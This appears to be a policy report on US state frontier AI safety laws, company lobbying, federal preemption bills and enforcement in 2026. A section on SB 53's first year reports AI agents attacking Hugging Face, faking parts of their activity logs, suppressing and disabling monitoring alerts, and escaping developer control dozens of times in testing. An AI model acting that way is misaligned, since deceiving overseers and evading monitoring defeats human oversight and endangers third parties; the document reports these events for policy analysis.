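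By July 2026, Anthropic was asking states for more than SB 53 required. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local policy work, told Politico, "transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore", as quoted by Tokmakov. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which summarizes the same article, the company had endorsed progressively stricter bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

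Tokmakov compares this strategy to a ratchet and credits it with moving states from self-reporting to outside audits in about ten months. The dates don't support giving Anthropic so much credit. Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed audits in Illinois when Anthropic published its own, milder transparency proposal in 2025. Anthropic helped keep audits in the Illinois legislation by supporting bills that included them, but it seems to have adopted the idea from others. New York's final act also wasn't stricter than SB 53 in every respect, since it lacked whistleblower protection.

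Anthropic also compromised by accepting SB 315 in place of the stricter SB 3261, so the two companies ended up supporting the same Illinois law. They disagreed again in Massachusetts, where Anthropic, unlike OpenAI and Google, supported outside evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Anthropic's campaign has been narrow. The company has published proposals on job losses from AI and promised that taxpayers will not have to pay for data centres, but Zeff, in a Wired newsletter, found no comparable effort to pass state laws on either subject. Fernandez replied that the company was already discussing other issues with state legislators.

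Critics attribute a much larger role to Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and accused it of seeking rules that would benefit it (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This is implausible as an explanation for state AI legislation in general. Only about 3% of the 2025 bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's count dealt with frontier or foundation models, and legislators had introduced several of those before Anthropic endorsed any of them. More plausibly, Anthropic's support made it harder for other companies to argue that frontier developers could not comply.

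Anthropic's position on preemption is closer to OpenAI's than its state campaign suggests. In June 2026, it asked Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices leaked. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

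Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that any preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the draft to give states a clearer role, such as in setting standards for independent evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quoted this statement and argued that the draft fell well short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should come before preemption. A company can push for stricter state laws while being willing to give up some of them in negotiations over a federal law.

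### Trade groups and start-ups

The rest of the industry did not unite behind either strategy. TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed the Illinois audits even though OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said in December 2026 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". He told a Washington panel that conflicting state rules could lead some companies to withdraw services, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

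Matching laws would answer much of Schruers's objection, but not that of start-up groups, which worry about what the shared rules contain. Engine, which represents start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the template in California and New York may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else, because it will affect start-ups that build on frontier models. Engine does not explain how. The laws place their main duties on large developers, so the most likely effect on other companies is indirect, through higher prices or later access to new models.

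### Political spending

Companies and their executives have also spent money to influence who writes AI laws. Much of it goes through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. The figures below cover different kinds of spending, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Source of money | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
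| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future, a super PAC network | $25 million |
| Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI regulation | $20 million |
| Super PACs backed by Meta and Google | Ten California legislative races | $10.7 million |

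The first two amounts come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the third from AiNews' *AI Companies Enter U.S. Politics as Anthropic Backs AI Regulation Efforts*, and the last from Politico. Technology companies spent roughly another $40 million lobbying on all subjects in California in 2025, according to a CalMatters estimate cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*.

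Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. It supports Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican running for the Senate, who favours federal legislation to block state AI laws. The network has also spent well over $1 million opposing the US House campaign of Assemblymember Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of RAISE. Public First Action opposes federal limits on state AI laws and supports candidates of both parties who share that view, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

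OpenAI says the Brockmans donated personally, and in June 2026 it said it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. The Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence on government, responded with a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane had taken part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. His participation is compatible with OpenAI having no control later, but it makes the separation less complete than OpenAI's statement suggests.

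*AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI's efforts to win over the states and its president's support for Leading the Future, a group that wants to override them, as two parts of one contest over who gets to regulate. The two efforts are compatible if state laws are meant to prepare for a federal one. But they conflict over what that federal law should contain, because OpenAI has asked for mandatory safety requirements and Leading the Future supports candidates who oppose restrictions on AI.

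Most of this money could not have influenced the state laws, because it went to congressional elections or came after California and New York had acted. It matters more for preemption and future sponsors. A legislator who saw what Bores faced might hesitate to sponsor a strict bill, or might seek a company's approval first.

### Testing the claim of an industry model bill

The content of the frontier laws is the best evidence that they follow an industry model. Politico found that the California and New York laws "largely reflect" OpenAI's preferred policies, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Governor Hochul moved New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, as OpenAI wanted. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the talks that produced the final text.

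Politico's finding could reflect changes in OpenAI's preferences as well as in the laws. In August 2025, the company wanted California to accept compliance with other frameworks in place of the state's own rules. By June 2026, it wanted Congress to adopt the rules California had enacted. The laws and OpenAI's policies agree partly because OpenAI came to accept laws it had failed to stop.

The texts also developed differently from a model bill. Advocacy groups co-sponsored the California bills, Bores drafted RAISE before sending it to the companies, and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. By contrast, technology companies had supported the template for the state privacy laws.

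OpenAI's endorsement of audits in Illinois is further evidence against the claim. Calvin told Politico that he would have expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits, and that he was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement. He said that "everything up until Illinois looked extremely reactive and haphazard", while Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. Calvin is one of OpenAI's opponents, so he had no reason to flatter the company, though he did have a reason to portray its earlier lobbying as incompetent. His description fits the record well. OpenAI asked for federal preemption, then an exemption in California, then limits on liability in Illinois, and got none of them in the form it wanted.

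Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask separately what led a legislator to introduce a bill and what shaped the version that passed. The table gives the most likely answer to each question.

| Bill | Who started it | Company influence on the later text |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Senator Scott Wiener and advocacy groups | Probable, but no public record links OpenAI to particular changes |
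| New York RAISE Act | Bores | Strong, through Hochul |
| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI, with Senator Bill Cunningham as sponsor | The bill failed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Senator Mary Edly-Allen, building on earlier bills | Strong, through private talks that also involved others |
| Utah HB 286 | Representative Doug Fiefia, probably with a draft from advocates | No sign of any |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Massachusetts senators | Undecided, with OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides |

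Legislators would probably have introduced most of these bills even if the companies had stayed out of state politics. Without the companies' involvement, New York might have ended up with a stricter law, though Hochul had her own objections to RAISE and might have vetoed it. The companies' clearest effect was to make the enacted laws more alike and less demanding than the bills advocates and sponsors first proposed.

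OpenAI may initiate more state bills in 2027. Lehane told Politico that the California, New York and Illinois laws could serve as templates for other Democratic-led states, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November elections, as Lau and colleagues reported. In September, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Amazon lobbyist and the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, to run policy work in the Northeast, and hired a Republican from Meta to run it in the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). If legislators with no earlier interest in frontier AI introduce copies of SB 315 after meeting these lobbyists, the term "industry model bill" would fit much better than it does now.

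Lehane expected frontier laws in Republican states to put more emphasis on children's safety. Advocates had reached the same conclusion months earlier with the Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills. Fiefia said in December that he would reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

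## Federal attempts to override the state laws

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, and neither the president nor a federal agency can override them without authority from Congress. The most serious attempt is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would replace most of the duties in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 with federal ones, many of them copied from the state texts. Its Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

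### The record since July 2025

The dates come mainly from two news articles, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Measure | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of a budget bill | Would have bound states if enacted | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
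| September 16, 2025 | H.R. 5388, a temporary moratorium | Would bind states if enacted | Not enacted |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies, not states | Litigation task force, threat to broadband funds |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | None | Asked Congress for a national standard |
| June 4, 2026 | Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | None | Its authors split it into separate bills |
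| July 1, 2026 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None by itself | FTC asked for public comment |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Would bind states if enacted | Not enacted |
| November 19, 2026 | Summary of a revised FRONTIER Act | None | Full text not released |

The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter there, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. The moratorium would also have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules, so a senator could oppose it and still support a national standard. Two months later, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combined a temporary moratorium with a requirement for a federal plan.

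### Why an order or a policy statement is not enough

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Federal law includes statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The president can use one to tell the attorney general to sue California, but only a court can strike down the state's law.

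Executive Order 14365 pressures states in two ways. It creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge states' AI laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reported. It also makes any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for the part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme that funds purposes other than building networks. States could challenge the funding condition in court by arguing that Congress never authorised it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The article describes the administration's efforts as stalled in the courts, but the objections it cites are threats and letters, not rulings.

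The White House's March framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It acknowledged in effect that the administration needed a statute.

In July, the FTC took a different approach, proposing a policy statement that describes laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts recognize implied preemption when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. But a policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law, and courts do not have to agree.

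The theory also fits frontier transparency laws poorly. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but a developer can publish a safety framework without deceiving anyone. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is true of an FTC policy statement, but it is probably too broad as a general claim, since binding FTC rules can displace state laws that conflict with them.

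### What lawsuits could argue

The administration's clearest result so far came in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

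The suits may have hastened the change, but there were other reasons for it. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed its start. Colorado changed the law before a court ruled, so the case set no precedent for other states.

Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's preemption efforts mentions no suit against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, but it is a short news article and could easily have omitted one. A challenger would have two main constitutional arguments.

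One legal argument against the state laws relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. California's SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so a discrimination claim would be hard to make. A challenger would more likely argue that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry.

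The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to argue that a state law is unconstitutional because of its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, and farmers in other states raised almost all of those pigs. The court let the ban stand and refused to treat large effects outside California as enough to make it unconstitutional. A state frontier AI law similarly imposes costs on developers everywhere, as the pork law did on farmers.

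The similarity of the state laws also helps the states here. If a developer can use one safety framework in California, New York and Illinois, the third law adds little extra burden. Illinois's audit requirement is the provision most open to challenge because neither of the other states requires an audit and the developer has to pay for it.

The other argument is that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. States have considerable freedom to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, but courts are stricter about compelled statements on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech.

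A developer could argue that deciding when a model poses a catastrophic risk is also a matter of opinion, and that the state cannot force the developer to publish that opinion. California could answer that a framework describes the company's own tests and precautions, much as a label describes what a product contains. The duty to publish a framework is probably the hardest part of SB 53 to defend against this argument. The duty to report incidents confidentially is easier to defend, and the whistleblower protections hardly raise the issue. A court might therefore strike down some duties and leave the rest in force.

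### Whether federal threats deterred states

Legislators may avoid a fight with the White House even if they expect to win in court. The New York University count gives this some support, since 29 states had enacted new AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 39 a year earlier. But the drop could have other causes, and the count shows no clear pattern by broadband funding or party control.

Evidence from individual states is more informative. In Virginia, the chair of the legislature's technology committee said the order had stopped legislators from regulating AI that year, the most direct testimony that it deterred anyone. In Utah, the White House opposed a particular bill, so the pressure came as much from party leaders in Washington as from the order. Colorado faced lawsuits.

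Several states still enacted AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following summer. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him on May 7 to veto it. Democrats governed all three states. Federal pressure probably stopped or weakened some legislation where leaders were undecided or wanted to stay on good terms with the president, but it did not stop states that were already committed. It also can't explain most of the failures of frontier bills, since such bills usually fail even without federal pressure.

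### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their 269-page draft on June 4. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models and given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and businesses used AI.

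The line between development and use worried state legislators. On June 16, a group of 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter warning that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. Their concern was plausible, because a rule about what a chatbot may tell a child can also require its developer to train it differently. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would affect more than frontier laws, naming a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

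As a single bill, the draft would have needed to pass through as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it up, and the frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its preemption has no expiry date. The draft's preemption expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Keith reported that Representative Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's frontier bill, attacked the FRONTIER Act over a three-year provision at a Washington panel on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That provision was in the June draft, and his objection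 is stronger against a bill with no time limit.

The bill also omits the draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that the bill would let any member of the public report an incident to the Commerce Department but would not protect employees from being fired for doing so.

The sponsors had a political reason to compromise. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass and that the president would sign. Industry groups also make an economic case for preemption. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Using the association's own assumptions, he attributed $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster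 adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so readers can infer very little from it about three laws that mainly affect a handful of developers.

### What the federal texts took from the states

The June draft used SB 53's $500 million revenue test and its definition of catastrophic harm. It also required published safety frameworks and an outside audit every six months. The FRONTIER Act kept most of these provisions and borrowed from all three state laws.

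| Provision in the FRONTIER Act | Closest state text | What the federal bill changes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53 | Nothing in the figures |
| Published safety framework | SB 53 | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Summary of risks from internal use every three months | SB 53 | Goes to the Commerce Department |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | RAISE and SB 315 | Goes to the Commerce Department |
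| Ownership statement and fee | RAISE and SB 315 | Goes to the Commerce Department |
| Yearly compliance audit | SB 315 | Covers only compliance with the framework |
| Licensed verification organisations | Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813 | Mandatory for the largest developers |

Much of the wording is also the same. The bill lists "theft by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit, a California legal term that Illinois had already copied. Auditors would decide whether a developer had "substantially complied" and assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Both phrases are in SB 315, and the second goes back to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The dates are consistent with the federal drafters copying from Illinois, though they could also have used SB 1047 or a draft that advocates had circulated.

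Several of the bill's cross-references identify definitions by letter, although the definitions are numbered. The letters match the order of the bill's own definitions, so they probably come from an earlier version of the bill rather than from state law.

The bill differs most clearly from the state laws in how it defines a large company. It would replace the $500 million revenue test with two conditions, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would have the heavier duties under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have them only under the state laws.

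The federal bill is stricter than any of the state laws in several ways. It would count unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, a rule that California dropped from SB 53 before passing it. It would also create an additional category for very large developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed organisation would judge, at least every six months, whether such a company's precautions were good enough for its models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The state audits only check whether a company has kept its own promises or met the law's disclosure duties.

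The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last about 45 days, and later orders 90 days at a time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. Supporters of the state laws therefore face a harder choice, because accepting a federal limit on state rules would not necessarily mean accepting weaker rules.

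### What section 9(b) would do to the three state laws

Section 9(b) would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could not go beyond the federal rules in these areas. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own agencies' use of it, and enforce general laws that do not target developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws the clause targets.

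Under the revised bill that Trahan summarized in November, the federal standard would be a minimum instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would stand. The table's last column assumes that the revised bill otherwise keeps the duties in H.R. 9925.

| State law | Under the ceiling in H.R. 9925 | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Loses its published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports; keeps whistleblower protection and CalCompute | The 15-day incident deadline gives way to 72 hours; whistleblower protection stands |
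| RAISE | Loses its frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and perhaps its ownership statements | The state office can probably still require further disclosures |
| SB 315 | Loses the same reporting duties and its yearly audit; keeps whistleblower protection | The audit probably stands where it covers more than the federal one |

New York would lose the most under a ceiling, because its law has no whistleblower protection and consists almost entirely of disclosure and reporting duties. It is less clear whether the ceiling would bar the law's ownership statements. Section 9 bars "registration" requirements only in connection with reducing catastrophic risk, and New York could argue that naming a company's owners serves a different purpose.

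The bill does not define "new," which could cause a larger dispute. A state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acts is not new. That reading would save all three existing laws and block only later ones. The ban on *enforcing* such laws and the summary from Trahan's office both suggest that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws too. But judges give varying weight to sponsors' explanations. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new."

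The ceiling also does not cover how safe models must be, since its three areas concern only what developers disclose, who checks them and what they report. Read literally, section 9(b) would stop New York from requiring a published safety framework but might let it ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as the original RAISE Act would have done. The sponsors probably did not intend this. Their exception for state rules on the use of AI excludes obligations concerning a model's development or release, which suggests that they expected the bill to block those too. A court could also find that a state release ban conflicted with the federal system.

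A more practical problem is that the bill could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, a year before the federal one began. During that year, developers would probably keep their frameworks online, but they could weaken them or break their commitments without breaching either law. AVERI asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready.

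States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. If the Justice Department then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A state that wanted stricter enforcement than the administration did could therefore start a case but might not control how it proceeded.

A federal floor would avoid the gap for stronger state duties, but someone would have to decide which duties are stronger. Illinois's audit covers a developer's transparency reports and summaries of internal risk as well as its framework, while the federal compliance audit covers only the framework. For very large developers, though, the federal bill adds the six-monthly review of whether their precautions are adequate, which is more demanding than Illinois's audit. A court comparing the laws as a whole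 might reach a different answer from one comparing them provision by provision.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave any remaining conflicts to the courts, Keith reported. Fiefia preferred to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he plans to reintroduce a state bill on catastrophic risk, which suggests that he sees state action as a substitute for a federal law that does not yet exist.

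### The Congress that meets in January 2027

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cited a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

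House Democrats could pass that version without Republican votes, but Democrats could not make it law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat is filled and everyone votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

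President Trump would also have to accept a federal floor that left the strictest state laws in force, after a year in which his administration tried to remove them. He might more readily sign a ceiling that overrode those laws, but that might be harder to get through a Democratic House. Obernolte's support therefore matters more for winning over Republican senators and the White House than for passing Trahan's bill in the House.

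## What a further state law adds

California's SB 53 already binds nearly all leading American AI developers, so a copy of it in another state would give them almost no new duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, advises developers to run one compliance programme for California, New York and Illinois. A further law can still be useful if it gives another official the power to sue, contains a stricter clause, stays in force if California's law does not, influences Congress or helps regulators learn. Most of these gains depend on how well SB 53 works, and its first year was not encouraging.

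### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, a month after his law took effect, Senator Scott Wiener said it was too soon to judge it, Broadband Breakfast reported. Events that summer were a better test of the law.

The duty to publish is the easiest one for outsiders to check. On May 27, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the framework voluntary, although California had required a published safety framework since January.

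SB 53 requires companies to keep their published promises but lets them promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

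Outsiders can't count the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) explained that the state may not release them in response to public records requests, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly report with anonymised totals, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

The year's most prominent incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The same article says SB 53 also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

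According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the attack because nobody died or was injured and because the law excludes safety evaluations. The second reason is uncertain, since the exclusion covers only a model's deception of its developer in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. California could perhaps have argued that this deception was reportable, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

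A later case seems closer to meeting the definition. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Because reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

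Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, but mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and filed the suit on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers many kinds of unlawful practices, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies,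 which would also violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. But it also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could matter far more to the company than fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

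The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The incidents are self-reported, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Under a broader reporting duty, the state could have learned about at least some of them without an investigation.

New York and Illinois largely copied California's definition of an incident, so their laws have the same gap and add little to California's. Even if they had been in force in July, they probably would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

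### A second enforcer

An attorney general in another state might act when California's would not. California has a financial reason to be lenient because AI investment helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital the state attracted that year was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. California's current attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued despite this incentive, but a successor might not.

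Attorneys general don't need a frontier law to act. By August 4, a group of 15 led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the attack and warned that the company might have broken consumer protection law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition pressing OpenAI for information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Iowa, Alabama and Pennsylvania have no frontier transparency law. At least eight states were also suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, the Associated Press reported.

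Consumer protection law mostly helps after someone has learned of a problem. It doesn't generally require a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident. A frontier law can therefore help a second attorney general mainly by providing early information. Illinois requires developers to report incidents to both the attorney general and the emergency agency, according to Crowell & Moring. These reports could be valuable, given Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But they only help with incidents that the law covers.

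### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the value of another enforcer depends on a few assumptions. They are not estimates of how likely enforcement is.

Suppose a large frontier developer breaks its safety framework, and the attorney general of each state with a frontier law would act with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If *n* states have such a law, the chance that at least one attorney general acts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

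| States with a frontier law | Chance that at least one acts | Percentage points added by the latest law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 51% | 21 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.7 |
| 4 | 76% | 10.3 |

California alone has a 30% chance of acting. Including New York and Illinois raises the chance that at least one state acts by 35.7 percentage points, to 65.7%. A fourth state would add only 10.3 points, because in most cases one of the first three would already have acted.

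Suppose there is a 40% chance that Congress enacts a ceiling that displaces all three laws. The extra state laws then add nothing in 40% of cases, so their expected gain falls to 0.6 × 35.7, or 21.4 points.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Fifteen attorneys general signed the same letter about the same incident, and a breach hidden from one of them will probably stay hidden from the rest. A simple way to model this is to suppose that all three make the same decision with probability *c* and otherwise decide independently. Then *c* is also the correlation between any two of their decisions, and the gain from the extra laws is (1 − *c*) × 35.7.

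The gain also shrinks if New York and Illinois could have acted under consumer protection law. The last row below shows the gain if each state had a 0.2 probability of doing so even without a frontier law.

| Assumption | Gain from New York and Illinois | Expected gain with a 40% chance of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 35.7 points | 21.4 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 17.9 points | 10.7 points |
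| Correlation of 0.8 | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Independent, with consumer protection law as an alternative | 10.5 points | 6.3 points |

A federal floor would change the calculation because state laws would stay in force and a federal enforcer would be added. If that enforcer also acted with probability 0.3, there would be a 51% chance that California or the federal government acted. Adding New York and Illinois would raise the chance that at least one enforcer acted to 76%, a gain of 25 percentage points. With a 40% chance of a floor, instead of a ceiling, and a 60% chance of no federal law, the expected gain from the two state laws would be 0.6 × 35.7 + 0.4 × 25, or 31.4 points.

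The FRONTIER Act complicates the ceiling case because it would let state attorneys general sue over breaches of the federal duties. A state could then still enforce them without having passed its own frontier law.

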